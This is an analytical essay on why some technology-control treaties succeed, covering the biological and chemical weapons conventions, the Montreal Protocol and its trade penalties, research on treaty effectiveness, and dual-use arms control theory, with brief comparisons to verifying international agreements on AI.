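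No other country at the talks withheld its support, according to a Geneva official quoted in Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. The remaining delegates could not agree on a report of their work because they were divided over whether to blame the United States. Mahley suggested alternatives such as codes of ethics for scientists. The British specialists Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the decision a "huge mistake based on illogical assessments". Some Americans also disagreed with it. At the House hearing where Mahley gave the testimony published as *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), the former ambassador James Leonard accepted that the protocol was imperfect but argued that completing it would make the United States safer.

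Mahley made a strong case that the visits would rarely catch anyone. He also claimed that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not have produced reliable information, which amounts to an argument against inspecting biology at all. But inspections can be useful without catching anyone, because a government that expects visitors has to maintain a cover story, move equipment and trust more people to keep quiet. A programme the size of Biopreparat would have had to do this for years. It is unclear how much this would have deterred a determined state. Mahley was weighing this uncertain benefit against burdens that American companies and laboratories would certainly have borne. The talks might have failed even with American support, since the dispute over export controls was unresolved.

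### Talks about talks

The members did not seriously return to verification until 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the convention. The United States appeared to change its position in September 2025, when President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged members to use the political opening instead of picking over the details. Trump had given few details, and The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) notes that he spent less than two minutes on the subject. In August 2026 American delegates were still questioning whether any verification arrangement should be legally binding.

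The working group missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025. It decides by consensus, so any government can block a decision, and Russia and Iran have raised the most objections in recent sessions. Richard Guthrie, who has followed the treaty's meetings for two decades, described the August session in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Delegates spent part of the first day declining to confirm in public what they had accepted in private. The chairman sent them home early to consider whether they wanted "to be serious". The mood improved later in the week, and by the end they had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft.

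The group is further from success than that figure makes it look, because all agreement is provisional until delegates accept the whole document, and they have left the hardest questions until last. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out the old dispute over whether exporting countries may refuse to sell biological materials and equipment. The complete draft would set up one body for scientific advice, another for international cooperation and a further working group to discuss verification, but no inspectorate. More than half a century after the treaty was signed, members are still negotiating whether and how to hold talks on inspections.

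The working group holds its final session from 7 to 11 December 2026 and reports to a review conference in 2027. The one after that is due in 2032. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, was still optimistic in August but warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

### How the chemical inspections work

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. It has 193 members and its own agency in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which governments modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Like the BWC, the treaty is a ban, but it also needed a way to supervise ordinary factories because the chemical industry uses many of the same substances as weapons makers.

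It does this with three lists, called schedules, which rank chemicals by risk and civilian usefulness. Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have been used as weapons, or easily could be, and have few other uses. States may keep only very small amounts, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment. Schedule 2 covers dangerous chemicals with modest commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in large quantities. The lists determine how closely inspectors watch a plant, but the ban also covers chemicals that aren't on them. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon if someone makes or uses it as one, so a state can't escape the treaty by inventing a new chemical.

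A company that handles listed chemicals above certain amounts reports to an office in its government, which sends the figures to The Hague every year. Inspectors then visit selected plants to check that the declarations are accurate and that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals there. They focus most on the plants with the most dangerous chemicals. Several thousand sites are open to inspection, but inspectors visit only a couple of hundred in a normal year, so a low-risk plant may go a long time without an inspection.

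The treaty also lets a member that suspects another of cheating demand a challenge inspection at any site, declared or not, with as little as 12 hours' notice. The suspect cannot refuse, and the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Yet no government has ever demanded one. An accuser has to reveal what it knows and risks being inspected in return, and if inspectors find nothing, they have in effect cleared the suspect. The threat of an inspection may deter some cheating, but the effect is probably weak because nobody has carried out the threat in almost three decades.

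The CWC's greatest success was the destruction of existing weapons. Members declared more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents, most of it Russian or American, and inspectors watched its destruction. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States, the last country with a declared stockpile, in July 2023. Both missed the original deadline of 2007 and the extended deadline of 2012, but other members tolerated the delay because inspectors could see that the work was continuing. Unlike New START, which only capped the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, the CWC eliminated the declared weapons.

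### Syria, Salisbury and the price of a breach

The inspectors could watch the destruction of only those stockpiles that governments declared. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a nerve-agent attack on a suburb of Damascus had killed hundreds of people and the United States had threatened air strikes. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But Syrian government forces kept using chemical weapons, as investigators from the UN and the OPCW later concluded. Russia used its Security Council veto to protect its ally Syria and end the joint investigation. The United States bombed Syrian targets in 2017, and again in 2018 with Britain and France. In April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's rights in the organisation, including its vote. President Bashar al-Assad stayed in power until December 2024, when rebels overthrew him for reasons largely unrelated to the treaty.

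Russia had officially destroyed its last chemical weapons before March 2018, when someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Skripal survived, but a local woman died after coming into contact with the poison. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility, and more than 20 countries expelled over 100 Russian diplomats. The following year, the OPCW's members agreed to add this family of nerve agents to Schedule 1, the first time they had extended the lists. Neither response prevented the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent in 2020. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) reports that Britain announced sanctions in July 2026 on seven scientists and two laboratories. Britain links them to the Salisbury attack and to a chemical that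 it believes killed Navalny in 2024.

The United States has also accused Russian troops of using chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia lost its bid for re-election to the OPCW's Executive Council, but Wasil and colleagues report that as of 2024 the organisation had not opened a formal inspection, because it considered the evidence it had received "insufficiently substantiated".

Routine factory inspections did not expose any of these breaches. Other countries found out because somebody used the weapons and left victims. This weakens the simple claim that the CWC works because it has inspections and the BWC fails because it has none, although inspections may have deterred some programmes, and nobody can count those. The OPCW contributed most after an attack, when its laboratories could confirm the chemical used and make a denial harder to believe. Punishment came mostly from individual governments,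 and it was much milder for Russia, which has a UN Security Council veto and nuclear weapons, than for Syria.

### Why only one treaty got inspectors

Mahley gave a physical explanation in his 2001 speech. Chemicals one step away from a weapon also have legitimate uses, but only a limited number of plants can make them profitably. The chemicals are toxic and corrosive, so those plants need recognisable equipment. Governments can therefore list the plants, and any plant left off the list looks suspicious for that reason alone. They cannot make a comparable list for biology, because almost any facility of reasonable size could be converted to weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of such facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and they constantly opened, closed and moved. This is a difference in distinguishability, meaning how easily outsiders can tell a forbidden use from a permitted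 one.

AI resembles both the chemical and biological industries. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on projects that use thousands of specialised chips for months, because these, like chemical plants, are large enough to find and count. Small-scale uses of AI may be as hard to follow as work in biological laboratories.

But physical differences can't be the whole explanation. In 2001 only the United States rejected the biological protocol outright, though other governments knew the same facts about laboratories. Some of those governments were still holding out for changes to the text. American officials also disagreed with one another. Secretary of State Colin Powell said the Clinton administration would probably have rejected the text too. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated that administration's policy on biological weapons, replied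 that it would have "embraced" the protocol.

Commercial secrecy also only partly explains why one treaty has inspections and the other doesn't. Baker and colleagues observe that verification has historically had to avoid leaking security secrets and, to a lesser extent, trade secrets. Chemical companies had trade secrets too, yet the main American industry association campaigned for the CWC, partly because the treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it. Firms stood to lose customers if their government didn't join. The treaty also lets a company cover equipment unrelated to the inspection. Biotechnology firms faced similar risks to their secrets but no prospect of losing trade.

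The military value of the weapons and the timing of the talks mattered at least as much. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the BWC existed, on advice that they were unpredictable and that the United States, with its nuclear arsenal, did not need them. He could therefore sign a treaty without worrying much about enforcement. But both superpowers had tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons and trained their armies to fight in contaminated areas, so neither was willing to disarm without watching the other do the same. The talks dragged on until Mikhail Gorbachev accepted inspections on Soviet soil in the late 1980s. If the BWC's negotiators had met 20 years later, they might well have obtained some inspections, though probably not effective ones.

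### Did states give up only what they did not want?

A cynical reading of both treaties is that governments gave up weapons they had already decided were useless. This fits the American decision on biological weapons almost perfectly. It fits the end of the large chemical arsenals fairly well, because by 1990 the superpowers' stocks were old and expensive to guard, and most modern armies could protect themselves against gas. The Soviet Union did want biological weapons, and it built more of them after signing the BWC.

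The reading is less convincing for weaker states. Iraq used chemical weapons extensively against Iran in the 1980s and found them valuable, and Syria regarded its stockpile as a deterrent against Israel. Iraq disarmed after losing a war, and Syria gave up most of its declared weapons under the threat of one. This suggests that stronger states can enforce a ban on states that still want the weapon, if they are willing to use force.

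How much a government wants a weapon also depends on whether its rivals have it. The United States could give up nerve gas more easily once inspectors were watching Russia do the same. CBW Events credits the BWC with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as commentators had feared, even though it has no inspections. That is plausible but hard to prove, because nobody knows how far the weapons would have spread without the convention, just as nobody knows how many nuclear states there would have been without the non-proliferation treaty. At the least, both conventions made such weapons hard for a government to defend in public. The Soviet Union hid its biological programme, and Syria and Russia deny their chemical attacks.

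The great powers gave up biological and chemical weapons when they had nuclear and conventional weapons that served the same military purposes better, and their civilian industries lost very little. No government or company has a comparable substitute for advanced AI, so the cynical reading of these bans is discouraging for AI even if it is only half true.

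## The ozone treaty: trade penalties and substitutes

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had far more civilian uses than nerve gas or anthrax. By the 1970s people relied on them for refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans, insulating foam and cleaning circuit boards. They were cheap, nonflammable and nontoxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer. Thirteen years later, 24 countries signed the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987). Every member of the United Nations has since ratified it, and production of CFCs for ordinary uses has almost ended.

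### How the limits tightened

The first limits were modest. Members agreed to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from 1993 and 50 per cent from 1998. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so governments could control it through chemical plants and customs offices without tracking every refrigerator. Developing countries that used under 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay each limit by ten years.

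Halving consumption would not have saved the ozone layer, but an unusual rule in the treaty lets members tighten the timetable for any substance already on the list without ratifying anything new. They try to reach consensus first. If that fails, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes most of the developing countries and most of the others. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it. The biological weapons talks, by contrast, still require consensus. Members used the ozone rule in 1990 to replace the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. Adding a new substance, however, requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

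Poorer countries also wanted help with the cost. In 1990 members created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra cost of, for example, refitting a refrigerator factory. The fund now faces a shortfall. The treaty's expert panel estimated that it needed $1.23–1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. At a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, members agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new money, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat. They had provided a record $965 million for the previous three years (KT Press, *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions*, 2026).

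The treaty also penalises countries that stay out. *Article 4*, in the Ozone Secretariat's edition of the text, required members to ban imports of CFCs from non-members starting in January 1990. Later rules covered goods that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Under the original text, which East Germany printed in its Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), a country's exports to non-members would count as its own consumption from 1993, so it would have to use less at home. An amendment replaced this with an outright export ban.

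Members that miss their targets usually get help before they face penalties. In 1995 Russia admitted that it could not stop using CFCs on time. The other members arranged funding to close its plants but restricted its exports of the chemicals in the meantime. Russia ended production a few years late.

### Barrett's ten countries

The economist Scott Barrett gave the best-known explanation for why so many countries joined the treaty and stayed. His paper *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* starts from the fact that nobody can force a country to join a treaty or stop it from leaving. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each country must do better inside it than outside, given what the others are doing. This is difficult when countries benefit from a cleaner atmosphere even if they didn't help pay for it. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett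 (1998) proved that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation in a simple game of this kind. Depending on the problem, that number can be anywhere from fewer than three to at least 200.

Suppose there are ten identical countries. Cutting emissions costs a country 5 and brings every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. A country that cuts alone ends up 4 worse off, so none does. If all ten cut, each receives 10, pays 5 and is 5 better off. But any one country could then stop cutting, pay nothing and still receive 9.

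Now let the members of a treaty restrict trade with outsiders, so that each member's restrictions cost an outsider 1. If *k* countries are already members, joining changes a country's payoff by

1 − 5 + *k*

A country that joins gains 1 from its own cut, loses 5 by making it, and avoids penalties worth *k*, the number of countries already in the treaty. If there are four members, it does equally well by joining or staying out. Once there are five, each further country gains by joining, until all ten are members. A treaty with only two or three members falls apart, because each would gain by leaving.

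The restrictions have turned the free-riding problem into a coordination game, in which each country's best choice depends on what the others choose. The outcome is stable if every country joins, but also if none does. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) show in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that linking trade to a shared benefit produces a coordination game at best, so someone still has to get enough countries to join for the rest to follow. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators dealt with this by delaying its start until at least 11 states, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so early members did not risk acting alone.

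The example leaves out the trade that members lose. If each member also loses 1 for every country outside the treaty, a country that joins loses 9 − *k* in trade with the countries still outside, and the change in its payoff becomes 2*k* − 13.

| Countries already in | Change from joining: no restrictions | Restrictions cost only outsiders | Restrictions cost both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −4 | −13 |
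| 5 | −4 | +1 | −3 |
| 7 | −4 | +3 | +1 |
| 9 | −4 | +5 | +5 |

The threshold rises from five members to seven. Once all ten have joined, the restrictions harm nobody, because there are no outsiders left. But the early members have to be willing to harm themselves, and outsiders may doubt that they will. This was a small worry with CFCs, because chemical companies in member countries had a reason to support the restrictions. They were cutting their own output and did not want competitors elsewhere to take their customers.

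Real countries also differ in size, in how much they lose through restraint and in how much they trade, and outsiders may retaliate with their own restrictions. In the example, no country has a reason to act alone, although some countries did have one with CFCs.

There is little direct evidence of how much the penalties mattered, because almost every country joined and members rarely had to apply them for long. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes the tipping point much as Barrett does, with each new member shrinking the market left to non-members. It also notes that India was planning to make and use more CFCs and at first refused to join. India and China both joined only after other members had promised money. The penalties and the payments came within a few years of each other and both encouraged countries to join, so nobody can say which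 persuaded India. Still, the idea that the penalties mattered fits a wider finding that treaties with some means of enforcement tend to work better than those without.

### An illegal gas in the air

The treaty has no inspectors, and members report their own figures. Yet anyone with the right instruments can check the total. CFCs have no natural source, and scientists know roughly how fast they break down, so they can work out how much the world must be emitting:

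emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed

This resembles the sums that nuclear inspectors do for plutonium, except that the warehouse is the whole atmosphere.

In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air, which had been falling steadily, had fallen only about half as fast after 2012. The gas was once common in insulating foam, but governments had reported almost no production since 2006. The team calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or about a quarter, and suspected a source in eastern Asia. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies admitted using CFC-11. In 2019 researchers used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China,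 mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

Chinese authorities raided producers and closed illegal plants, although they disputed that the operations they found could account for so much gas. By 2019 global emissions were back to roughly their earlier level. The other members imposed no penalty on China. Some of the illegal gas remains in foam and will leak out over decades. South Sudan News Agency's *Scientists said the recovery of the ozone layer is back on track* reports Montzka's comment that a large stock of this gas could add a few years to the delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

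The breach went on for several years before outsiders could prove it, but then it ended quickly, a much better outcome than with the secret Soviet biological programme. Detection involved some luck, because monitoring stations happened to be downwind of the factories. Researchers could trace only about half of the increase in emissions to a location, since much of the world has too few stations. Members discussed adding more at the Kigali meeting but reached no decision. They also responded to an unexplained gap between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, mainly by encouraging countries to share data voluntarily.

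### What happened to the ozone layer

The Ozone Secretariat says 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out. Their level in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to 1980 values by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

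The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the long-term trend. The 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades, while the 2026 hole was the largest in ten years because of unusual weather. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) quotes the scientist Paul Newman as saying that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels. American researchers now expect the hole to recover by the 2070s.

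The ozone layer may recover later than expected, partly because the treaty still lets companies make ozone-depleting chemicals as raw materials for other products. Negotiators allowed this exemption because they assumed that only 0.5 per cent of the chemicals would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that these leaks are slowing the recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that the leaks and space debris together could delay it by up to a decade.

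Some of the substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), spare the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases. Members did not agree to limit them until the Kigali Amendment of 2016. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

### Was it an easy problem?

Trade penalties may get too much of the credit. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists several features that made ozone easier to address than most global problems, including strong scientific agreement, reasonable substitutes and a danger that was simple to explain. For most countries, estimated benefits exceeded costs, and some influential countries had reason to act even alone. During the negotiations, the US government estimated that acting unilaterally would cost about $20 billion and bring long-run benefits worth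 more than $1 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. These estimates depend heavily on the value assigned to future lives, but the benefits would still have exceeded the costs if the costs had been many times higher. In terms of the example, the United States' benefit from its own cut was far above 5.

This explains why Washington wanted a treaty, but not why countries with less skin cancer and growing demand for refrigerators joined. Penalties and payments seem to have mattered much more to those countries.

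The small number of producers also helped. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It had long opposed regulation, but in 1986 it backed international limits, and in March 1988 it promised to stop making the chemicals. DuPont probably expected to profit from substitutes, but it had cut back its search for them around 1980, when the threat of American regulation faded, and resumed it in 1986, when the threat returned. Most substitutes were not ready for sale when governments signed the treaty. The prospect of limits created a market for them, and their arrival then made stricter limits affordable. The treaty thus helped bring about the substitutes that contributed to its success, although no law could have produced them if the chemistry had been unworkable.

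Visible harm explains the original agreement less well than people often assume. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, which alarmed the public, but researchers firmly established that CFCs had caused it only around the time of the signing and in the months that followed. The hole probably did more to speed up the later phase-out than to produce the first, cautious limits.

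### Kyoto without the penalties

Negotiators tried a similar design for greenhouse gases in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. Rich countries accepted binding limits and poor ones did not, but the protocol did not restrict trade with outsiders. The United States never ratified it. A member that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30 per cent, in the next period, but it could avoid this by refusing new targets or leaving. Canada, far above its limit, announced its withdrawal in 2011 and faced no penalty. Røgeberg and colleagues, cited in *Pessimism and Optimism in the Debate on Climate Change*, judged Kyoto "a largely ineffective treaty".

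Trade penalties might not have rescued it. Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, but that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. Almost everything a country exports takes energy to make, so a serious boycott would also be very expensive for the treaty's members. He recommends separate agreements on individual gases and sectors, which would make each part of the problem more like the ozone problem.

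A technology that is widely used and still improving is hard to control for much the same reason as fossil fuels, and for other reasons too. Governments could ban CFCs without asking anyone to give up refrigeration because substitutes could do the same job, but advanced AI has no such substitute. A laboratory can identify CFC-11 in a piece of foam by its fixed chemical composition, whereas a rule that describes today's dangerous AI systems may not cover later ones. An adjustment rule like the ozone treaty's would help members change a limit quickly, but they would first have to agree on what to measure. Unlike releasing CFCs, running a forbidden AI system leaves no lasting trace in the air that other countries could detect.

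As the technology improved, countries would also lose more by forgoing it. Suppose the loss rose from 5 to 20. Joining would then change a country's payoff by 1 − 20 + *k*, which is −10 even when all nine other countries are members. Members could threaten outsiders with the loss of something more valuable, such as advanced chips, but the countries that make the chips would then lose some of their best customers.

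## Which technologies states manage to control: evidence across many treaties

The treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and on the ozone layer are among the best known in the world, so they may not be typical. Researchers have also studied much larger groups of agreements to find out whether treaties usually achieve their aims and why states sign so few treaties that limit weapons.

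### Do treaties achieve their aims?

Countries have made more than 250,000 treaties, but until recently nobody had pulled together the research on whether they work. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues did so in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), with methods that medical researchers use to judge treatments. The project covered 53 treaties. The team went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. Only about 82 of them reported their results in enough detail for the team to combine, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, Nautilus' interview with co-author Mathieu Poirier.

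The studies measured very different things, from trade to child labour, so the team converted each result to a common scale, the z-statistic:

z = estimated effect ÷ standard error

The standard error indicates how uncertain the estimate is. Researchers usually take a z-statistic of about 2 or more as a sign that the effect is not just chance. Z-statistics make very different studies comparable, but they depend on the size of the study as well as the size of the effect, so a small effect in a very large study can produce a high z-statistic.

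Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what their makers intended. The team found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Some treaties may even have done harm. The studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade to less. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, suggests that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that they will face few consequences for ignoring them. But because every UN member except the United States has ratified the children's convention, researchers have almost no non-members to compare with the members, and could easily mistake some other change for the effect of the treaty.

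The team also compared four design features: procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty's governing body, seemed to help. Trade treaties worked with or without enforcement. Treaties that a few countries negotiated among themselves did better than those with hundreds of signatories. The measured effects were larger soon after signing than after ratification. Poirier thinks this could mean that the negotiations themselves change how governments behave. It could also mean that governments sign when they have already decided to change.

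Despite its title, the review is only weak evidence that arms control fails. It covered 53 treaties across six fields, only one of which was security, so few can have been about weapons. It also left out treaties between just two countries, which excludes the agreements between Washington and Moscow behind most of the cuts in nuclear arsenals. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties outside trade have either failed or been "insufficiently studied". An average can also hide individual successes. Environmental treaties as a group showed no effect, yet the ozone treaty nearly ended the production of CFCs for ordinary uses. The review is still a good reason not to assume that a security treaty will work, and a stronger reason not to sign a treaty that lacks penalties.

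A review of this kind can only include treaties that exist, and governments have never agreed on any limit for many of their weapons.

### Enough transparency, but not too much

Political scientists have long puzzled over why rivals so rarely agree to limit their weapons. If two rivals each build 100 missiles, they may end up no safer than if each had built ten, and much poorer, so both would gain from agreeing on ten. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2020) explains the rarity of such agreements by the problem of monitoring. Each side has to see enough of the other's forces to know that the other is keeping its word, but what it sees may also help it to attack. An inspector who counts the missiles at a base also learns where the base is and how well soldiers guard it.

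A simplified version of the argument needs only two numbers. Let *d* be the least monitoring that would detect serious cheating in time, and *s* the most that a state can allow without endangering itself. The two sides can agree on a level of monitoring only if

*d* ≤ *s*

Suppose that, on a scale of transparency from 0 to 10, detecting cheating requires at least 6 and each state can safely allow up to 8. Any level from 6 to 8 will work. If the states can safely allow only 4, no level will work, even if both governments want to disarm and neither plans to cheat. Good relations may make each side less afraid of what the other might do with the information, but they can't close a large gap on their own.

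Coe and Vaynman looked for this trade-off between transparency and security in three cases: the great powers between the world wars, the superpowers in the Cold War, and Iraq after its defeat in 1991. By their estimate, these arms races account for almost 40 per cent of all the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq obstructed inspectors despite heavy pressure to accept them, which Coe and Vaynman attribute partly to its fear that the inspections would help the United States attack it.

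The theory is hard to apply because nobody can observe *d* or *s* directly. A government that refuses inspectors because it fears attack behaves much like one that refuses because it intends to cheat, and some governments, including Stalin's in 1946, probably had both motives. It is easier to ask which technologies tend to widen the gap between *d* and *s*.

### Two ways in which technologies differ

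Vaynman later took up this question with Tristan Volpe in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They point out that almost all military technology has some civilian use, so calling a technology dual-use explains very little about whether states can control it. Rockets, aircraft and reactors are all dual-use, and states have signed agreements limiting the military side of each. Vaynman and Volpe think two differences between technologies matter most.

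The first is distinguishability, in this case between military and civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four attributes:

1. Physical properties. A warship has heavy guns and armour that a freighter lacks, whereas a dangerous microbe looks the same in a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory.
2. The path of development. Civilian and military versions may share equipment and methods until a late stage, as reactor fuel and bomb material do, or they may need different factories from the start.
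3. Deployment. In the 1970s the superpowers kept their missiles in underground silos but launched spacecraft from open pads at well-known sites.
4. Speed of conversion. If a factory needs a year to switch to weapons, other countries have a year to notice.

These attributes can point in different directions, in which case the authors weigh them and settle on a single grade, high or low.

The second difference is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. The authors judge this by how many tasks the technology performs and how cheap it is to adopt. They borrow both tests from economists' work on general-purpose technologies, so a general-purpose technology is highly integrated almost by definition.

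Integration matters because it makes inspections riskier for the country being inspected. Suppose governments banned armed drones and sent inspectors to check that a civilian drone factory was not making any. The inspectors might learn how many drones the country could build in a war, and find weaknesses that its unarmed military drones share. They might also see how the company makes its power systems, which would interest its competitors. A nuclear plant has secrets too, but they reveal little about a country's tanks, aircraft or other industries.

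Low distinguishability raises *d*, the amount of monitoring a treaty needs, and high integration lowers *s*, the amount a state can tolerate.

### Four combinations

To avoid picking only convenient examples, Vaynman and Volpe tried to cover every technology that modern states have used as a weapon or to carry one. They checked their list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 and arrived at 24 technologies. Five changed grade over time, which makes 29 cases.

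| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Few obstacles to agreement: long-range missiles since 1970 (2 cases) | Agreements with few or no inspections: warships, aircraft (16 cases) |
| Hard to tell apart | Agreements that need intrusive inspections: nuclear technology (6 cases) | The "dead zone": drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970 (5 cases) |

Long-range missiles are the best example of a technology that had few uses and was easy to tell apart from its civilian counterpart, but only because the technology had changed. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for spacecraft and weapons, so the Americans wanted inspectors at both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s space rockets had become larger, while missiles had gone into silos. The Americans stopped demanding inspections,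 and the two sides agreed on limits. A declassified American intelligence assessment from 1971 said missiles had become easier to distinguish from space rockets because of differences between the rockets themselves. Better spy satellites, the usual explanation for the change, certainly helped too.

Ships have many military and civilian uses, but a battleship is easy to tell apart from a merchant vessel. In the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, the great powers limited the tonnage of their battleships and aircraft carriers without inspections, which might have exposed other secrets in their shipyards. They relied on their intelligence services to monitor construction. In later treaties on aircraft and armoured vehicles, which are easier to hide, states accepted inspections but restricted where and when inspectors could go.

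Military and civilian nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. This made inspections necessary, and they were tolerable because nuclear technology has few uses. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal secrets from their nuclear industry. They did not mention any danger to the rest of their military, and they saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that they had no bomb. But states reached agreements in only three of the six cases in this group: nuclear technology, chemical weapons and early biological weapons.

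A technology in the dead zone is widely used, and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Inspectors would need extensive access, and almost anything they saw might expose other secrets. Attempts to ban anti-satellite weapons ran into this problem. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. In talks with the Americans in 1978 and 1979, the Soviets repeatedly asked that a ban include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was civilian but could not find an acceptable way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a full ban, and that inspections could themselves create "an unacceptable risk". Talks failed again at the end of the 1980s.

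### Chemistry, biology and a doubtful grade

The two treaties on chemical and biological weapons are a harder test. Vaynman and Volpe group chemical technology with nuclear technology, as having few uses but with military and civilian ones that are hard to tell apart. They put biology in the same group until 1953, around the start of modern molecular biology, and in the dead zone after that. This fits what happened, since the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors and the biological one does not.

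But the grades are debatable. The paper describes both chemical and biological weapons as belonging to specialised military units, while the related civilian industries reach into much of the economy. It classifies chemistry as having few uses because its military role is small, and the same reasoning seems to apply to biology. The grid also gives both technologies a low grade for distinguishability, although Mahley argued that chemical plants were much easier to identify than biological ones. Grades of only high or low may be too coarse to show that difference.

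The Biological Weapons Convention is also the only arms control agreement the authors find in the dead zone. They count it as support for their theory because its verification is so poor. This seems a fair judgement of the treaty, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since having no agreement and having a defective one both count as support.

### How much the technology explains

Vaynman and Volpe claim only that technology matters all else being equal, and other factors usually differ between cases. The naval treaties limited ships that were easy to identify and count. This distinguishability helped the powers reach an agreement, but Japan no longer wanted to keep it, and the system collapsed after Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave.

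Politics could also explain some of the failures. The first talks on anti-satellite weapons ended as relations between the superpowers deteriorated, culminating in the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. The authors reply that the same two governments signed a missile treaty in June 1979, when the satellite talks were already stuck. In 1987 the two governments again agreed on missiles, banning those of intermediate range, but could not agree about satellites. This comparison is probably the best evidence in the study, because the state of relations was roughly constant while the technology differed.

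It does not control for how much each government wanted an agreement. From 1983 the Reagan administration was planning a partly space-based missile defence, which a strict ban on anti-satellite weapons could have obstructed. Officials who do not want a treaty can always say that it is unverifiable. The administration's officials also had good technical grounds for saying so, and it is difficult to know how much verification mattered to them and how much missile defence did.

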